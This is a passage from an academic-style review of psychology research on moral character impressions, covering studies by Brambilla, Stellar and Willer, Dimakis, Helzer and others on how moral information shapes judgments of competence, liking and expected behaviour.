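A judgment of character can also change how people see the act. In one well-known experiment, an executive releases a product knowing that it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. When the product will help the environment, most say he did not help it intentionally. Uhlmann and colleagues cite an analysis in which the executive's apparent values explained these answers better than the goodness or badness of his actions did. In another study, participants remembered a restaurant bill as larger when the customer had deliberately left without paying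 than when he had forgotten. Uhlmann and colleagues argue that such effects can be reasonable, because someone's character is useful evidence when the facts are unclear. This may justify the judgments about the executive's intentions, but it doesn't justify the memories of the bill, because a customer's motives are not evidence of what his meal cost.

### Revising an impression

In *Changing Impressions* (2019), Brambilla, Carraro and colleagues tested whether moral information changes an existing impression of someone more than other information does. In the first experiment, 40 Italian students saw a photograph of a man with a sentence about him, such as "He has lied to his parents", and rated their overall impression of him from 1 to 7. They then read a second sentence that gave the opposite impression, such as one about his being friendly to a colleague, and rated him again. Each student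 did this 72 times, with moral and sociable acts in every combination.

A second experiment, with 40 other students, replaced sociability with competence. In the third, 267 participants each read about one man, called Fabio, and said how much they would like to meet, talk to and interact with him. The table gives the average change in rating after the second act.

| Experiment | Good moral act | Good non-moral act | Bad moral act | Bad non-moral act |
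| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (morality and sociability) | +1.46 | +0.88 | −1.95 | −1.28 |
| 2 (morality and competence) | +1.48 | +1.28 | −2.01 | −1.55 |
| 3 (morality and competence) | +0.51 | +0.04 | −0.77 | −0.22 |

Moral acts produced the larger change in all six comparisons. In the first experiment, this may only reflect the greater weight of morality in first impressions, since moral acts also produced stronger first impressions than sociable ones. In the second, good moral acts and good displays of competence made almost equally favourable first impressions (4.58 and 4.54), but the moral acts did more to improve a bad one. The third experiment had the same pattern. Good moral information therefore seems to count for more when it contradicts what people already believe, although the difference in the second experiment was small. The first two experiments also used only three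 acts of each kind, compared with six in the third, so their results may depend partly on which acts the researchers chose.

In line with the functional explanation, participants in the third experiment rated the moral acts as more informative about Fabio's intentions (3.94 versus 2.85 on a 7-point scale), and in a mediation analysis this difference accounted for part of the larger change. Participants' estimates of how common the acts were did not help explain the effect. As in the earlier analysis of threat, though, the researchers measured the supposed cause but did not manipulate it.

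Bad acts changed ratings more than good acts in every experiment, but this was true of unfriendly and incompetent acts as well as immoral ones. Brambilla and colleagues found no clear sign that morality's advantage over friendliness and competence was greater for bad acts than for good ones. They suggest that immoral acts may be especially influential only at some stages of forming an impression.

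### From morality to competence

The client goes a step further in doubting the adviser's investments, because hiding a fee is not obviously evidence of poor investment skill. Stellar and Willer first asked 98 people whether they would make this kind of inference about a doctor who had cheated on his spouse, an engineer who had neglected an elderly parent and a waiter who had shoplifted. In all three cases, 82% said the misconduct was irrelevant to job competence.

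Other participants then rated people's competence after learning about misconduct of this kind. In one study, 98 students rated how well a researcher, a banker and a teacher would do their jobs, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after learning something about that person's private life. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after students learned of something immoral and rose by 0.37 after something moral. In the next study, 490 students rated how good people were at their jobs, giving an average of 4.57 to those who had behaved immorally and 7.40 to those who had behaved morally.

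That study also had a comparison group, who read about people who had either failed to learn a new skill, such as swimming or painting, or picked it up quickly. The ratings differed little (6.29 and 6.63), even though learning a skill seems to be better evidence of ability than marital fidelity is. Stellar and Willer acknowledge that the moral information was also more extreme, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its moral content.

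They conclude that people may be unaware of how much moral information affects their judgments of competence. This is plausible, but one group of people called misconduct irrelevant and a different group later made the ratings. To show that individuals act against their own stated view, a study would need to collect both the view and the ratings from the same people.

Stellar and Willer argue that the result is more than a halo effect, because a pure halo should affect all good traits about equally. They told 190 participants that a man had done something moral or immoral, such as giving money to homeless children or stealing from a collection for them, and asked how far he had each of 41 other good traits, none of them strongly moral. The man's conduct had more effect on traits that other people had rated as more social, and on traits that were slightly moral. The effect did not detectably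 depend on how positive a trait was. If the spread ran along a single good-bad scale, the most positive traits should have changed most. However, all 41 traits were positive, so the test covered only part of that scale.

A later study is more informative on this point. Its 193 participants saw a man's average ratings from ten coworkers, which were high or low for either morality or warmth, defined as being sociable, happy, agreeable, funny and playful. Participants then estimated, from 1 to 10, how the coworkers had rated him on other traits. The table shows how much higher these estimates were when the ratings they saw were high rather than low.

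| Rating that varied | Friendly | Ethical | Competent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | 4.04 | 1.54 | −0.23 |
| Morality | 1.91 | 4.36 | 0.99 |

Warmth and morality each affected the other, but only morality had a detectable effect on competence. If that effect came from a general impression of goodness, warmth should have affected competence too. One weakness is that the study defined morality partly as how "good" the man was, which may have conveyed broader approval than a word like "honest" would.

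Stellar and Willer suggest that people take immoral behaviour as a sign of low social intelligence, the ability to handle social situations well, which people regard as part of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In the study with coworkers' ratings, perceived social intelligence accounted for part of the effect, but not after the researchers adjusted for perceived general intelligence. In another study, participants watched a man either share or keep $40 in an economic game, then guessed how well he would do at building a tower. His selfishness affected their guesses about equally whether he would be working alone or in a group, although social intelligence should matter more in a group.

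The last study tested the explanation directly by telling some participants that the man was highly socially intelligent. Participants who were told nothing about his social intelligence rated the moral man as significantly more competent than the immoral man (6.44 versus 5.56). Among those told he was highly socially intelligent, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (6.58 versus 6.28). But the two differences were not significantly different from each other, so the study doesn't establish that the information removed the effect.

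A moral judgment may also spread through people's own theories about how traits are connected. Rom (2017) found in six studies that people form theories about how one of their own traits causes another, and that these theories guide their beliefs about others. Someone who credits her honesty to self-discipline might therefore doubt a liar's discipline, while someone with a different theory might not.

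These findings seem to conflict with the earlier study of the invented Ortandesi, in which describing the group as immoral hardly changed how competent or sociable it seemed. But the students in that study had also read direct descriptions of the group's competence and sociability. Stellar and Willer described people as moderately competent or gave no information about their competence, and they expect moral information to matter less when the evidence of ability is strong. People may use a moral judgment to infer someone's other traits mainly when they have little direct information about those traits. If so, the client who knows only about the hidden fee will doubt the adviser's skill more than one who has also seen ten years of good returns.

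Liking someone can also affect judgments of their moral character. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports that people judged someone's moral character more favourably if that person had mimicked them or shared their preferences. Moral information reduced this bias, and eliminated it in some of the studies. Moral information also changed initial judgments based on liking more than liking changed initial judgments based on moral information, apparently because people felt more certain when they had started with moral information.

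### One scale or several kinds of bad person

If the client concludes that her adviser is a bad person, she might rate the adviser lower on a scale from good to bad and expect more of every vice. Or she might see the adviser as a particular kind of bad person, such as a swindler, and expect more lies but not more violence. Few studies examined this difference directly until recently, though it also matters for language models.

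Landy and Perry (2024), in *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character*, examined how people combine several pieces of moral information. In five studies, four of which were preregistered, with 720 participants in total, they measured the importance of different traits by asking people directly and by process tracing, which follows the information people use as they make a judgment. The traits that mattered most were honesty, helpfulness, compassion, loyalty and responsibility. Participants seemed to simply average the information they had.

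In a summary for the Cognitive Science Society, *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, Landy and Perry give the example of Sam, a colleague who always tells the truth, even when it is cruel. Suppose Sam scores 10 out of 10 for honesty and 2 for compassion, an average of 6. Learning that Sam is also fairly loyal (a 6) would not change the average, whereas if people added the scores, any favourable fact would improve their opinion. Landy and Perry also found that the more often someone showed a moral trait, the more moral they seemed. The relationship was linear, with no point at which the trait became excessive.

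If a single forgery outweighs several honest acts, people must be doing more than simple averaging. But Landy and Perry varied how often people displayed good traits, and a rule that works for frequencies may not work for one very revealing act. Their finding is also about how people combine moral traits with one another, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that charm and skill count differently in good and bad people.

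An average only summarizes what someone already knows about a person. Two people could have the same low average for different reasons, and observers might expect different things of them. Dimakis (2024) tested this in *Perceiving Different Types of Bad People*, a University of Oregon dissertation. She collected 50 characteristics of bad people, partly by asking students to list them. Another 121 students then sorted the characteristics into piles, each representing a type of person. They made about seven piles on average, and the most common names for them were "narcissist", "psychopath" and "abuser".

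The number of types is partly a matter of choice. The usual statistical criteria favoured three groups, which Dimakis describes as violent, bigoted and selfish people. She preferred seven because they were closer to the distinctions students made themselves: psychopath, criminal, abuser, bigot, bully, narcissist and manipulator. Students also agreed more about some types than others. 78% put all the bigot's characteristics, or all but one, in the same pile, compared with 37% for the abuser. Because students were told to sort the characteristics into types of people, the task can't show that they would think in types without prompting.

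The final study is a better test. Dimakis gave 250 students three characteristics of a person and asked them to rate, from 1 to 11, how likely that person was to have other characteristics. The "psychopathic" characteristics included murder and cruelty to animals, the "abusive" ones rape and child abuse, and the "bigoted" ones racism and homophobia.

| Type of person described | Psychopathic characteristic | Abusive characteristic | Bigoted characteristic |
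| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychopath | 9.77 | 10.02 | 7.52 |
| Abuser | 7.22 | 9.99 | 7.74 |
| Bigot | 4.01 | 6.23 | 10.40 |
| Narcissist | 3.26 | 5.31 | 7.12 |

Students rated the psychopath's characteristics as the most immoral, followed by the abuser's, the bigot's and, much lower, the narcissist's. The first two columns fit this single scale quite well, because students thought the people they rated as more immoral were more likely to have the worst vices. The last column doesn't fit, because students thought the psychopath was much less likely to be bigoted than the bigot, and only slightly more likely than the narcissist, despite rating his characteristics as the most immoral.

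There was still a strong general effect: students rated the likelihood of an unseen vice at 7.32 on average for people with bad characteristics and 2.09 for people with good ones. When Dimakis compared statistical models of these judgments, types alone predicted them better than scales alone, but the best model combined types with a single scale of morality. Students expected a bad person to have other vices of the same type, and vices of other types that were about equally immoral. Similarity in competence or sociability did not add to these expectations. The results are strong evidence against a one-dimensional model, as Dimakis says, but they are also evidence that a scale of morality is part of the explanation.

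Hartman and colleagues had earlier proposed a different addition to the good-bad scale, a dimension of strength that separates heroes and villains from victims. Their main evidence is people's ratings of their own moral identity, and people may judge others differently.

The types in Dimakis's study may partly reflect similarity of content. People can guess that someone who wants fewer rights for gay people also wants fewer for transgender people without having a detailed idea of a bigot. The types may also be specific to her participants, who were students at one university, about two-thirds of them liberal. In her first study, conservative students were less inclined to say that racist or sexist beliefs make someone a bad person, and more inclined to say that addiction and petty crime do. A sample with different politics might group the same 50 characteristics into different types.

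## What moral impressions predict about behaviour

Psychologists say that moral impressions "predict behaviour" in two senses, and the evidence for each is very different. An impression can predict what the person who holds it will do. A client who decides that her financial adviser is dishonest may ask more questions, move her money or warn a friend, even if she is wrong about the adviser. Her impression can also predict what the adviser will do next, but only if people who do one dishonest thing tend to do others.

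### What people try to find out

The first of two studies in *Looking for Honesty* (Brambilla, Rusconi and colleagues, 2011), with 60 participants, found that people forming an overall impression of someone wanted to know more about that person's morality than about their sociability.

The second study, with 98 participants, looked at the questions people ask to find out whether someone has a particular trait. Participants leaned towards questions where a favourable and an unfavourable answer would be about equally informative when the trait was sociability or competence, but for morality they preferred questions where the unfavourable answer would be more informative.

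This preference makes sense if bad acts reveal more than good ones. In the earlier invented example, a client who asked about forgery and learned that the adviser had forged a signature would be almost certain that the adviser was dishonest. Learning that there was no forgery would raise the probability of honesty from 50% to only about 56%.

### Approaching, avoiding and helping

Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues (2013), in *Morality and intergroup relations*, asked whether moral information also affects how people want to treat someone. Italian students saw a photograph of a 28-year-old man, either an Italian called Daniele or an Indian called Durjana, with a table that rated him "high" or "low" on honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness. In two of the three experiments, the table also rated his competence or sociability. The students then said how much they would like to cooperate with him,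 argue with him, avoid him and so on. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning a greater desire to interact.

| Experiment | Students | Trait varied | Desire to interact, high | Desire to interact, low | Partial eta squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83 | Morality | 6.30 | 3.87 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 165 | Morality | 6.12 | 3.97 | 0.46 |
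| 2 | 165 | Competence | 5.14 | 4.95 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 108 | Morality | 6.15 | 4.56 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 108 | Sociability | 5.58 | 5.13 | 0.03 |

Neither competence nor sociability had a statistically significant effect, even though the students didn't ignore those scores. In the second experiment, the competence scores changed the man's perceived competence by 4.32 points, while the moral scores changed his perceived morality by 3.88.

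In a follow-up with 125 participants, some learned nothing about the man's morality. Their desire to interact with him averaged 3.90, compared with 4.85 for those who read that he was moral and 2.88 for those who read that he was immoral. Good and bad moral information therefore changed this desire by about the same amount, whereas in most of the studies of impressions, bad acts had a larger effect than good ones.

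The man's nationality made no detectable difference to the effect of morality, but it did affect the kind of threat students saw in an immoral man. They saw an immoral Italian mainly as a threat to the reputation of Italians (4.43 on a 7-point scale, against 3.57 for physical safety), and an immoral Indian mainly as a threat to safety (3.91, against about 1.7 for reputation). In mediation analyses, the perceived threat to reputation helped to account for the wish to avoid the Italian, and the perceived threat to safety helped to account for the wish to avoid the Indian. The functional explanation of moral primacy, which is about a stranger's intentions, fits the result for the Indian better than the result for the Italian. People may also shun a dishonest member of their own group to avoid being associated with him.

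These were statements about an imaginary encounter, and students lose nothing by saying that they would avoid a liar. Pagliaro, Brambilla and colleagues (2013), in *Initial Impressions Determine Behaviours*, used a more realistic situation. They asked 79 teachers and other school employees for their impressions of a new school manager, their prospective boss, who was described as high or low in morality and high or low in competence. The manager's morality, rather than competence, determined the employees' first emotional reactions, which in turn accounted for how willing they were to help the manager settle in, both socially and with the work. An incompetent boss presumably needs more help than a competent one, which may have hidden some of the effect of competence. Cuadrado, López-Rodríguez and Constantin (2020), in *A matter of trust*, report a similar pattern in Spain, where seeing immigrants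 as moral led to more positive emotions, which increased willingness to help them. Both studies measured willingness to help rather than actual help.

### Choosing a partner

Friendships and business partnerships last longer than a first encounter, so a partner's character should matter more in them. Helzer and Critcher (2018), in *What Do We Evaluate When We Evaluate Moral Character?*, argue that moral traits are the ones people consider essential in a relationship. They asked 186 students to rate how morally relevant 40 good traits were, and how willing they would be to pursue a relationship with someone who lacked each one. Students were less willing to do without the traits rated as more moral, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 40 traits.

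The same students gave both ratings, so some may have reasoned from one to the other. A second study reduces this worry. Helzer and Critcher took 13 traits whose moral status is ambiguous, such as "reasonable", and labelled them moral for some participants and non-moral for others. Participants considered the traits more essential when they were labelled moral.

Investment games with real payments are a harder test, because a sender who puts character first when it has no bearing on the outcome will earn less. *Multiple Reputations* (de La Trobe, Brown and Walasek, 2024) reports three such games. In the first, 100 senders each played 18 rounds. In each round, the sender had 50 pence and chose how much to pass to a receiver. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the receiver decided how much to give back. Senders knew only whether the receiver was low, medium or high in "helpfulness"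 and in "competence". Helpfulness was the share of earlier winnings the receiver had given to a stranger, and competence was their score on a number puzzle.

The second game had the same rules and 252 senders, but the reputations were based on receivers' own reports of their charitable giving and their scores on an American college entrance test. In the third game, 254 senders had £1 each, and every 10 pence they spent gave the receiver one more puzzle to attempt. The experimenters split the winnings equally, so the receiver could not be selfish and only the receiver's competence affected the sender's earnings. The table shows the average number of pence sent.

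| Game | Reputation | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Helpfulness (relevant) | 13.6 | 19.4 | 27.6 |
| 1 | Competence (irrelevant) | 17.9 | 20.2 | 22.3 |
| 2 | Helpfulness (relevant) | 13.1 | 20.7 | 29.6 |
| 2 | Competence (irrelevant) | 19.3 | 21.1 | 23.0 |
| 3 | Competence (relevant) | 16.6 | 30.6 | 52.4 |
| 3 | Helpfulness (irrelevant) | 27.4 | 33.6 | 38.6 |

Senders relied mainly on whichever reputation affected their earnings. The relevant reputation had about three times the effect of the irrelevant one in the first and third games, and more than four times in the second. The games show no sign that character comes first regardless of the task. However, generosity is both a moral and a sociable trait, and the results might have been different if the receivers had been honest or dishonest.

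The irrelevant reputation still had some effect, mostly when the relevant one was good. In the first game, high rather than low competence was worth 6.9 pence to a very helpful receiver but only 2.2 pence to an unhelpful one. de La Trobe and colleagues suggest that people require a minimum of warmth before they consider competence. The third game doesn't fit this well, because competence there raised the amount sent by about 32 pence even when the receiver was unhelpful, judging from their figures.

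Senders may have assumed that helpfulness and competence go together. If so, they were mistaken, because among the senders themselves these traits were unrelated in the first experiment, and the more competent people were slightly less helpful in the other two. But receivers also gained from the money, so some senders may have been rewarding people they admired rather than making a bad forecast.

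### How well observers know someone's character

People believe that moral traits help predict behaviour. In *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?*, Pagliaro, Ellemers and colleagues (2016) asked 299 undergraduates to rate how well various traits predict a person's future behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 9. Moral traits averaged 7.05, competence traits 5.57 and sociability traits 5.53. The students also thought moral traits revealed more about a person's true nature and were more likely to last.

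We can check this belief by asking whether people who know the same person agree about that person's character. If a man's sister and his colleague both find him unusually fair, he probably behaves fairly at home and at work. Cohen, Panter and colleagues (2013), in *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, surveyed pairs of people who knew each other well. Participants tended to assume that the other person's moral character was like their own, but their ratings still agreed moderately well with that person's self-ratings.

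In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, by Helzer, Furr and colleagues, 173 people rated themselves and were rated by a total of 493 friends, relatives and acquaintances. For overall moral character, self-ratings correlated with one observer's ratings at 0.36, and two observers' ratings of the same person correlated at 0.24. Observers agreed with each other most about temperance, meaning self-control (0.35), and least about honesty (0.09).

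The figure for honesty is a problem for predicting dishonesty from reputation. Helzer and colleagues found less agreement about characteristics that depend on private thoughts and intentions, and a successful lie is private almost by definition. A friend can see that someone drinks too much but may never learn that he cheats on his taxes. Agreement also depended on the sample. Observers agreed fairly well about the overall character of people from the local community (0.36) but hardly at all about that of students (0.08).

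Observers could also agree without being accurate, if they all like the person or repeat the same gossip. Helzer and colleagues adjusted for how much observers liked the person, and the correlations barely changed. They think it unlikely that observers were just repeating what the person said about himself, because agreement was lower for more desirable characteristics, which people have most reason to advertise. But their study did not compare the ratings with the 173 people's behaviour.

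In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024) studied two samples totalling 458 people. They separated impressions of each person's moral character into the view shared by the person and those who knew them, the part found only in the person's own view, and the part found only in others' views, which is the person's reputation. People with a better moral character in the shared view donated more money in a laboratory game, but reputation alone was not linked to donations.

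PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self view reputation and shared perceptions* reports that the shared view accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in moral impressions, compared with about a quarter for people's own separate view of themselves. Pringle and colleagues describe moral impressions as largely idiosyncratic and strongly influenced by general positivity. So some of what people believe about one another's character predicts behaviour, but much of a typical impression doesn't. A donation in a game is also evidence of generosity, but only weak evidence of whether someone would hide a fee.

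### From one dishonest act to another

In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May tested whether children were consistently honest by giving them chances to cheat in different settings. The results were published in 1928. According to Helzer and colleagues, children who cheated on a test were more likely to cheat at a game, but the relationship was modest at best. Many psychologists then turned from studying character to studying the situations that make people in general behave well or badly.

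Some philosophers, known as situationists, went further. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* describes them as claiming that most people have no character traits that are stable and consistent across situations. That is a demanding standard for a trait. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, also called *Moral Character*, gives the example of someone who tells the truth to friends but regularly lies to parents and teachers. Few people would call that person honest, but a friend could predict very well how they would treat friends.

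Helzer and colleagues point out that strong effects of situations are not evidence against character. Suppose 2% of employees steal when a cash drawer is locked and 20% steal when it is unlocked. The same employees may still be the most likely to steal in both cases. The evidence for character depends on how strongly one of a person's acts predicts another.

A correlation of 0.2 reasonably illustrates a modest relationship. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 children cheat on a test, 300 cheat at a game, and the correlation between the two is 0.2. The probability that a child who cheated in one setting also cheats in the other is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion who cheat in each setting and *r* is the correlation. Here that is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 44%. Among children who were honest on the test, 24% cheat at the game. A teacher who catches a child cheating on the test should therefore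 consider that child more likely than the others to cheat at the game, but should still expect the child to play honestly.

The same correlation looks stronger when the acts are rare. If 5% of advisers hide fees, 5% falsify their expenses and the correlation is again 0.2, then 24% of those who hide fees also falsify expenses, compared with 4% of those who don't. Advisers who hide fees are therefore six times as likely to falsify expenses, but about three-quarters of them don't.

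Defenders of character reply that one act is a poor measure of a person. A child may cheat because of a headache or a careless teacher, but such influences tend to cancel out over many acts. Helzer and colleagues note that ratings of character already summarise many observations. If every pair of acts correlates at *r*, the correlation between the averages of two separate sets of *n* acts is *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The table gives the results of this standard formula, and of the matching one for predicting a single new act, when *r* is 0.2.

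| Acts in the record | Correlation with an equally long record | Correlation with one new act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

With twenty acts in each record, people's relative honesty looks very stable, even though any two acts are only weakly related. Hartshorne and May's result can therefore be compatible with the handbook chapter *Moral Character*, which describes moral dispositions as fairly consistent across situations and over time. But the last column never rises above 0.45, however long the record is. Aggregation makes it possible to predict how honest someone will be overall, but is much less useful for predicting what they will do on a particular occasion.

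The formula also assumes that all the acts are equally related, but hiding one fee probably predicts hiding the next better than it predicts cheating at cards. A long record from one setting can therefore make people too confident about behaviour in another. For example, friends of the person who lies only to parents and teachers would overestimate that person's honesty at home and at school.

### How much a single lapse justifies

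The client has good reason to suspect that an adviser who hid one fee has hidden others, since the motive and the opportunity are the same. She also has some reason to expect other kinds of dishonesty, but a modest correlation doesn't justify assuming that the adviser is probably dishonest in everything. Concluding that the adviser must also be bad at choosing investments, as participants in Stellar and Willer's experiments tended to do, looks mostly like a halo effect, because better-behaved people showed no sign of being more capable in the investment games.

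It is less clear whether a narrow lapse is evidence of general badness. Helzer and colleagues found that the six moral traits they measured, including honesty, fairness and compassion, correlated at 0.45 on average. Roughly half of the agreement about specific traits came from agreement about moral character as a whole, so general goodness is more than one observer's impression. But Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, point out that overall morality may resemble socioeconomic status, which summarises income, education and occupation without causing them. A pay rise improves someone's status without giving them a degree, and a lie could similarly make someone a worse person overall without making them more likely to be cruel.

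It can be sensible to avoid someone who will probably behave well, so strong avoidance alone doesn't show a halo. Suppose that falsified records would cost a client £50,000, and that the chance of falsification is 24% with an adviser who has hidden a fee and 4% with one who hasn't. Her expected loss is £12,000 with the first and £2,000 with the second, so she should leave the first adviser, even though that adviser would probably never falsify anything. To measure the halo, researchers would need to ask people how likely particular acts are and compare their answers with how often those acts really occur together. The ratings Pagliaro and colleagues collected, in which moral traits scored 7.05 out of 9 for predicting behaviour, can't be converted into probabilities.

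The gap between what people believe about character and how people behave also matters for language models, because they learn from what people write about one another rather than from watching them. Novelists and journalists often portray a person through acts that fit together, so dishonesty and cruelty may be more strongly correlated in text than in life. If so, a model could learn to infer more about someone from a single lapse than real people's behaviour would justify.

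## When competence or the perceiver's goals outweigh morality

In the investment games, people's goals affected where they put their money, but the games did not measure what people thought of the receiver. Other researchers have asked whether goals can change the impression itself, leading people to like someone dishonest or think badly of someone well-meaning who makes a mistake.

### Spies, jurors and selfish players

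In 2018 David Melnikoff and April Bailey challenged the idea that people prefer moral traits in others whatever the context. They ran four experiments in which some participants had a reason to want someone immoral. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin summarised the results in *Reply to Melnikoff and Bailey*, then disputed what they mean.

In the first experiment, participants played a lawyer and judged a possible juror. Those playing the defence attorney liked a merciful juror more than a merciless one, but those playing the prosecutor did not. In the second, participants liked a dishonest spy more than an honest one if the spy worked for the CIA against Islamic State, but not if the spy worked for Islamic State. The third used an implicit measure, which infers attitudes without asking about them directly. On this measure, single men liked an unfaithful woman as much as a faithful one.

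The fourth experiment used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. Players who had acted selfishly then judged possible partners. If an altruistic partner was likely to punish them, they liked that partner less than a partner who was unlikely to.

The World Economic Forum's *There's a strange paradox around liking people who are immoral* (2018) reports that people asked to hire a spy viewed the untrustworthy one more positively even though they considered that spy more immoral. This is evidence against the idea that they liked that spy because they thought lying to terrorists was not really immoral. Almost everyone also agreed that being merciless is more immoral than being merciful. The participants' goals seem to have changed whom they liked without changing whom they thought was moral.

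### Liking someone for a purpose

Landy and colleagues replied that the first two experiments measured warm feelings, whereas moral primacy is about overall impressions. Melnikoff and Bailey had also asked participants how much they would like to be friends with each person, and participants consistently preferred the moral one. Landy and colleagues consider the friendship question much closer to a measure of overall impressions.

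A client who wants to hide income from the tax office could be delighted to find an adviser who lies fluently, yet still think he is a crook and not want him as a friend. The dispute is partly about which of these attitudes to call her impression of him. Melnikoff and Bailey have good evidence that people can like an immoral trait when it serves their purpose, but much less evidence that people then judge its owner to be a better person overall.

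However, friendship isn't a neutral measure either. People confide in their friends and rely on them, so honesty is useful in a friend, just as lying is useful in a spy. Even if people prefer whatever traits suit their goals, they should still want the honest spy as a friend. The friendship ratings show that participants' liking for the dishonest spy was limited, but both sides can explain why.

Landy and colleagues also criticised individual experiments. Melnikoff and Bailey's own checks showed that mercy had more to do with warmth than morality, and the men's explicit answers in the third experiment conflicted with the implicit measure. The second experiment confounds dishonesty with competence, because a better liar is a more effective spy. That last criticism is fair, but the confound would be hard to avoid in any experiment about spies.

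They accepted the dictator game result, which supported a suggestion they had made in 2016. They now hold that people view morality in others positively as long as they believe they are pursuing moral ends themselves. Since most people think they are highly moral, exceptions should be uncommon. But a player who keeps most of the money may still feel like a decent person, and may dislike the altruistic partner only because of the likely punishment. If so, the exception arises whenever someone stands to lose from another person's morality, even if they consider themselves moral.

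### Experts who make mistakes

Stasiuk, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, agree that liking someone is different from having an overall impression of them, so they set out to measure overall impressions. They chose experts because clients depend on an expert's ability. A mechanic's competence, for example, benefits the car's owner, whereas in most earlier research a person's competence mainly benefited that person.

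They ran three online experiments with 413 Polish participants in total. Each participant read about one client's visit to a financial adviser, a car mechanic or a physician. The adviser either arranged a mortgage quickly or made a mistake on the forms that prevented the client from getting one. The mechanic either repaired a car before a holiday or left it broken, and the physician's operation for varicose veins either worked or had to be repeated. Participants also learned whether the expert mainly wanted to help or to make money. They rated the expert's competence and morality and gave an overall evaluation, all on scales from −5 to 5. The table shows the average overall evaluations.

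| Expert | Participants | Solved the problem | Made a mistake | Wanted to help | Wanted money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial adviser | 134 | 2.59 | −1.61 | 1.54 | −0.17 |
| Car mechanic | 141 | 2.51 | −1.28 | 1.44 | −0.34 |
| Physician | 138 | 2.14 | −2.23 | 1.59 | −1.33 |

Whether the expert solved the problem had a larger effect than the expert's intentions in every experiment. Partial eta squared was between 0.40 and 0.45 for solving the problem, and 0.14, 0.13 and 0.29 for intentions. (The paper gives 0.49 for the adviser's success, but its test statistic implies 0.45.) Stasiuk and colleagues also report that participants evaluated successful experts positively and unsuccessful ones negatively, whatever their intentions. This reverses the pattern Wojciszke and colleagues found in 1998, in which morality determined whether an impression was good or bad and competence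 affected only its strength.

Intentions had a clear effect on overall impressions in each of the three experiments. The abstract says the effect across all three was not significant, but that figure (−0.04) is only the direct effect, which is what remains after the analysis accounts for how moral and competent the expert seemed. If a greedy physician makes a worse impression only because he seems immoral, the analysis will show no direct effect of greed, even though greed caused the whole difference.

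Intentions had an indirect effect on the overall impression, through perceived morality, of 0.30 for the adviser, 0.22 for the mechanic and 0.32 for the physician. The indirect effects of success, through perceived competence, were almost the same (0.28, 0.25 and 0.34). Success had a larger overall effect because it also affected the impression directly, and because experts who made a mistake seemed less moral as well as less competent. They seemed less moral even though every story said the expert had carefully assessed the client's situation first.

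When Stasiuk and colleagues combined the experiments, perceived morality predicted the overall impression at least as well as perceived competence did (0.55 and 0.44, with overlapping margins of error). So these participants still cared whether an expert was moral, but they judged that morality partly by whether the expert had solved the problem.

Stasiuk and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this. One is a halo effect, in which participants first decided that the mechanic was bad and then marked him down on everything. If so, the indirect effects are hard to interpret, because the morality ratings would be partly a result of the overall impression. The other is that people treat doing a job properly as a moral duty, particularly when someone else is relying on it. Competence and morality would then be hard to separate in an expert, however carefully researchers worded the stories.

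### Were the moral and competence descriptions equally strong?

Botching a mortgage application is a clear failure, but wanting to earn money is an ordinary motive for a financial adviser. Participants rated the profit-seeking adviser's morality very slightly positive, at 0.12 on average. This adviser is far less immoral than one who hides fees or forges signatures. As with the invented Ortandesi, the strength of the two descriptions can be compared using these ratings. The last two columns of this table divide the change in the overall impression by the change in the perceived trait.

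| Expert | Change in perceived competence | Change in perceived morality | Impression change per point of competence | Impression change per point of morality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial adviser | 4.05 | 2.73 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| Car mechanic | 4.25 | 2.46 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Physician | 5.10 | 4.71 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The descriptions were badly matched for the adviser and the mechanic, and fairly well matched for the physician. Success had 2.5 times the effect of intentions for the adviser, 2.1 times for the mechanic and 1.5 times for the physician. After the adjustment, these ratios fall to about 1.7, 1.2 and 1.4. Competence still has the larger effect, so the mismatch explains only part of the result. The adjustment is rough because success also changed perceived morality, but its whole effect is counted as an effect of competence.

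For the Ortandesi, the same calculation gave 0.71 for morality and 0.25 for competence. The studies used different scales and very different targets, so this comparison is only suggestive. But morality seems to have counted about as much for the experts as for the immigrants, while competence counted three or four times as much for the experts. Competence therefore seems to have gained importance without morality losing much.

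The claim that success alone decides whether an impression is good or bad also depends on how bad the intentions were. If the effects of success and intentions simply add up, a physician who operated successfully for the money would score only about 0.8. One who had lied about whether the patient needed the operation might well have scored below zero. Stasiuk and colleagues found no sign in their main analyses that the effect of intentions depended on success, but they calculated that they would need 787 participants to detect a small effect of this kind, and each experiment had about 140.

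Their measure of overall impression is also a problem. It averaged three answers: how participants generally evaluated "this expert", whether they would take a problem of their own to the expert, and whether they would recommend the expert to others. The last two are about using the expert's services, and the first invites people to judge the mechanic as a mechanic. Someone might sensibly avoid a kind mechanic who can't repair cars and still think no less of him as a person. Landy and colleagues could therefore raise the same objection here as they did to the spy experiment.

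Success is also not quite the same as competence, as Landy and colleagues pointed out about the driver in the 1998 study. Every mistake by these experts left the client worse off, so participants may have been responding to the outcome rather than the skill. A fairer test might compare a poorly skilled mechanic who fixed the car by luck and a skilled one who failed through bad luck.

### Choosing someone for a job

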